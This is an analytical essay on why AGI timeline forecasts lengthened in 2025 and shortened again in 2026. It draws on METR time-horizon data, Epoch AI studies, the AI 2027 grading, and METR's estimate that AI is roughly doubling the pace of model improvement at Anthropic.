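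The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, where the median forecast was seven points too high. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) acknowledge in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI 2027's forecast was further off, at 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best model scored 74.5%. Progress in programming matters more to the fastest AGI forecasts than progress on the other benchmarks, because those forecasts depend on AI automating AI research. So people with the shortest timelines had some reason for disappointment, though it was narrower than the mood of late 2025 would suggest.

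### Skills that didn't spread

Reasoning models learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever it did on the successful attempts. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Many people in the industry hoped the skills would carry over to tasks that are harder to check, because earlier training in following instructions had generalised surprisingly well. By late 2025 it was clear that reasoning had not generalised as well. A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened their timeline, because it ruled out one route to unexpectedly fast progress.

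Later tests support the observation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so even within programming the gains may not have reached unfamiliar conditions. However, it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

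*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models, including some tests that required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Greenblatt's change of mind in early 2026 also suggests that gains are larger on tasks with easily checked results, since he was surprised by progress on large software projects of that kind.

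Of the four reasons for lengthening forecasts, models' weak judgment has held up best, but it doesn't necessarily mean AGI is further away. Companies can train models directly on messier work, and in January 2026 Wiblin expected that if agents became more independent, this would be why. AI research also includes a lot of work that can be checked, so models might speed it up a lot without good judgment, and the faster research might then lead to models with good judgment. Still, if AGI has to match people across most cognitive tasks, weak judgment is a reason to expect it later than benchmark scores alone suggest.

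### A one-off jump or a faster trend

The argument about thinking time led most directly to a forecast. According to Wiblin's summary, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, rather than from better reasoning. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world didn't have enough chips to extend that to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary use. Some agents already cost hundreds of dollars an hour to run, about as much as a human software engineer.

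Companies could instead do more reinforcement learning, which they pay for once rather than every time someone asks a question. Ord estimated that this might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict the next word. Next-word prediction corrects the model at every word, while a model that reasons for hundreds of pages learns only whether its final answer was right, not which step went wrong.

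If both arguments were right, reasoning models had produced a one-off jump, and progress should have slowed once companies ran short of chips. Greenblatt read the data similarly in August 2025, suggesting that the year's fast growth in time horizons could have been a single bump when o3 came out, with progress since then closer to its historical rate. *METR Time Horizons*, a later post about METR's figures, accepted that growth had become much faster but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of computing budgets.

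In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its estimates for 2025 using a larger set of tasks. It increased the total from 170 to 228, and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table shows how the estimates changed.

| Estimate | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
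| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4's time horizon (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5's time horizon | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |

GPT-5 was therefore better than it looked when forecasters were reacting to it. On the original figures, it fell 1.8 doublings short of the eight hours Greenblatt had thought possible. On the revised figures, it fell 1.2 doublings short, so about a third of the original shortfall came from the choice of tasks.

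The new figures were uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had raised recent horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced this to just over seven hours, although Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them. Starting from GPT-5's revised figure, Greenblatt's expected doubling every 170 days would have given about seven and a half hours by then. So in March 2026, someone who had lengthened their forecast could still have argued that progress was following the slower trend.

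The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those completion times as large as the usual difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

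Another reanalysis makes the progress since early 2025 more impressive. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking thirty. Models' time horizons rose through most of that range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, so the early doublings took less improvement than they seemed to. Above thirty minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so if horizons kept doubling at the same rate, the models must have been improving faster.

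Epoch AI's April study most directly tested whether progress had jumped once or moved to a faster trend. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each series and checked how well they predicted scores over the following six months. For the three measures that had accelerated, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models' line started higher and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on an exact rate. But a single jump followed by a return to the old pace was a poor description of the data.

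Forecasts made after the lengthening also proved too slow. In mid-January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast was much too conservative, even though the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

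Greenblatt's 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028 can be checked in the same way. At the time of the forecast, reaching that length required time horizons at 80% reliability to double every 96 days. METR measured 3.1 hours for Mythos in May 2026. Getting from there to 167 hours, a working month, takes 5.75 doublings in about 600 days, or one every 105 days. The required pace had eased slightly, so for nine months AI had kept up with a path that Greenblatt considered unlikely. But none of METR's tasks at that time took more than 30 hours, so nobody had tested the part of the path beyond that length.

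The slowdown that people inferred from Ord's analysis therefore hasn't happened, although the prediction for 2027 can't be judged yet. Ord could still be right about where the gains of 2024 and 2025 came from, but the inference also assumed that companies wouldn't find another way to turn computing power into ability, which they had done several times before. Wiblin made this point in January and wasn't confident in the argument because of it. Ord's point about cost also stands. Time horizons measure what a model can do regardless of price, and an AI that matches an engineer would change much less if it cost as much as the engineer than if it were cheap.

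### Learning on the job

Some people lengthened their forecasts because a model stops improving almost at once, whereas a new employee usually gets much better over the first few months. They thought this explained why models that did so well in demonstrations had changed so few workplaces. Patel, whom both Wiblin and Epoch AI quote on this, said models were getting more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted.

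The revenue figures cast doubt on the second half of that claim. Sales at the three companies grew almost fivefold in 2025, a year without visible progress on this ability, which researchers call continual learning. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers may pay for tools they are only trying out. But if the inability to learn had been holding back most of the value, sales should not have exceeded the forecasts of unusually optimistic people.

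The observation that models don't learn on the job still held in July 2026, according to Wiblin's follow-up episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. Its importance depends on the definition of AGI. An AI that replaces a lab's programmers may not need to learn on the job if the lab releases a better model every few months, but an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks probably does, because learning a new job is one of those tasks. The lack of continual learning is therefore a better reason to forecast a late date for AGI than for the automation of research. Even for AGI, it would add little delay if automated researchers could solve the problem quickly, as Kokotajlo expects.

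### Correcting AI 2027

The fourth reason came from the forecasters' own work. AI 2027 assumed that AI would speed up AI research substantially well before it could do all of a lab's programming. During 2025 the forecasters came to think this was too optimistic, partly because of evidence that AI tools sometimes slowed programmers down. Wiblin also mentions that the original model left out how each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Including this effect lengthened the project's timelines by one to two years.

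Lifland and Kokotajlo then graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction they calculated a pace, where 100% means events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means they moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse measure. Research speed-up was one of the areas that lagged. They estimated that AI was speeding up research at the end of 2025 about as much as they had originally thought it was when the scenario began.

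Some of the apparent delay came from an error in the curve on AI 2027's originally published graph. Coding time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace of that curve, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model at the scenario's speed.

By July the project's estimate of the overall pace had risen to about 75%, and in August it gave a range of 70–90%. The rise probably reflects faster progress, but the August grading also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. SWE-bench had been one of the clearest shortfalls among those scores, so removing it would raise the average even if nothing else had changed.

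If progress had stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the scenario's 2027 events would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That would have justified a delay of about one to one and a half years, but Kokotajlo moved his median two and a half years later after the scenario came out. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they put the same events between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The correction was well supported in February 2026, but by November METR's work at Anthropic had given Lifland and Kokotajlo reason to think the scenario's research speed-up had been too slow.

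### METR's report on Anthropic

The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

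The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. The score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The last column of the table adjusts each estimate using METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration. For example, a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7.

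| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) | Pace with AI's share alone |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 | 1.3 |

METR offers two explanations for the low figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than its competitors'. Most of the benchmarks in AECI have clear goals and checkable answers, so the weakness in judgment could persist even if the estimate of 1.9 is right.

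The redactions make the rest hard to assess. According to the opening note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The benchmark trend is public, so outsiders can examine the 1.9, but Anthropic withheld estimates of algorithmic progress, important data on research inputs, and much of the evidence about AI's share. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but the detailed support for that conclusion isn't public either. METR also thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

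If the estimate is right, researchers must be working much faster than the models are improving. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and round numbers make the argument easy to follow:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on the efficiency of the software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four, with no change in compute growth, requires three units from software.
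2. Better software requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power. Tripling output with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a labour speed-up of four to nine times at the start and perhaps ten times by now. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. These figures don't strongly confirm each other, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and the calculation starts from METR's own result. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) used different evidence, the amount of code Anthropic's contributors were merging per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–24. Kwa's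 models all implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. This conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with it.

AECI measures the models that the research produced, so it avoids a weakness of counting the code AI writes. Wiblin had warned that even if AI wrote 90% or 95% of a company's code, that might only offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. If the models are improving twice as fast, AI's help has more than offset that difficulty, at least on checkable tasks.

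AI 2027 has AI making overall progress 1.7 times as fast only around April 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's reconstruction, which is five months later than METR's figures imply. The 2025 correction was therefore probably right about how little AI was helping researchers that year, but the revised model was wrong about how quickly that help would grow. Lifland and colleagues tried several times to explain the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

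### Good updating or overreaction?

On the more charitable reading, forecasters responded sensibly to weak evidence in 2025 and then to stronger evidence in 2026. In August 2025 they had only eight months of results since o3. Over eight months, the 135-day doubling time measured in 2025 leads to a horizon about 1.5 times as long as the historical 210-day one does, but METR's estimate for each model was uncertain by roughly a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between models are less uncertain than that, because the models attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error. Even so, forecasters couldn't tell from the data whether o3 had been a jump or the start of a faster trend, so it was reasonable to give less weight to very fast scenarios.

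Predicting that progress would slow in 2026 was harder to justify, because it meant treating the limits of one method as limits on the whole field, although companies had already moved from larger training runs to human feedback and then to reasoning. People who only withdrew the extra confidence they had gained from o3 made a smaller mistake, if any. The Metaculus crowd as a whole did roughly that. Its median in late January 2026 was only about five months later than its last forecast before most people had reacted to o3, adjusted for the passing of time.

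The less charitable reading is that forecasters overreacted to the modest results of 2025 and then to METR's report. Mowshowitz accuses only some people of overreacting, and only in November 2026. He thinks they treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is one possibility. He agrees that timelines should have become shorter.

How much readers should change their minds after METR's report depends heavily on how far they trust it. Kokotajlo's model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times below 4%. Suppose METR would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real speed-up were much smaller. Starting from 4%, the probability after the report is 0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1), or 25%. If the chance of a false alarm is 2% instead of 10%, the probability is 63%. A reader who starts from 15%, because the model might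 be wrong, gets 59% even with the 10% false-alarm rate. Outsiders can't narrow this range much while the best evidence remains secret.

The AI Futures Project's methods also give different dates depending on the data used. Keeping only the runs of its model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November gives a median of February 2027 for SAR, the AI that replaces a lab's best researchers. Requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May as well makes the date later. Extrapolating from the productivity gains that staff have reported gives mid-2028. These figures make it defensible to treat 2027 as likely, but the earliest date depends on the least public part of METR's report.

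Mowshowitz also complains that many people should have updated months earlier, and this complaint has better support than the charge of overreaction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, described METR's main finding as what had "been obviously happening". Kwa's note and Anthropic's figures on code were available by July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. A forecaster who waited for the November report and then made a large update may have seemed to be overreacting when they were actually updating late.

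AECI scores in 2027 should help to distinguish between the two possibilities. If they keep rising by 29 points a year or more, the November forecasts will look too late. If growth falls back towards 15 points a year, the forecasters will have mistaken a burst of progress for a trend.
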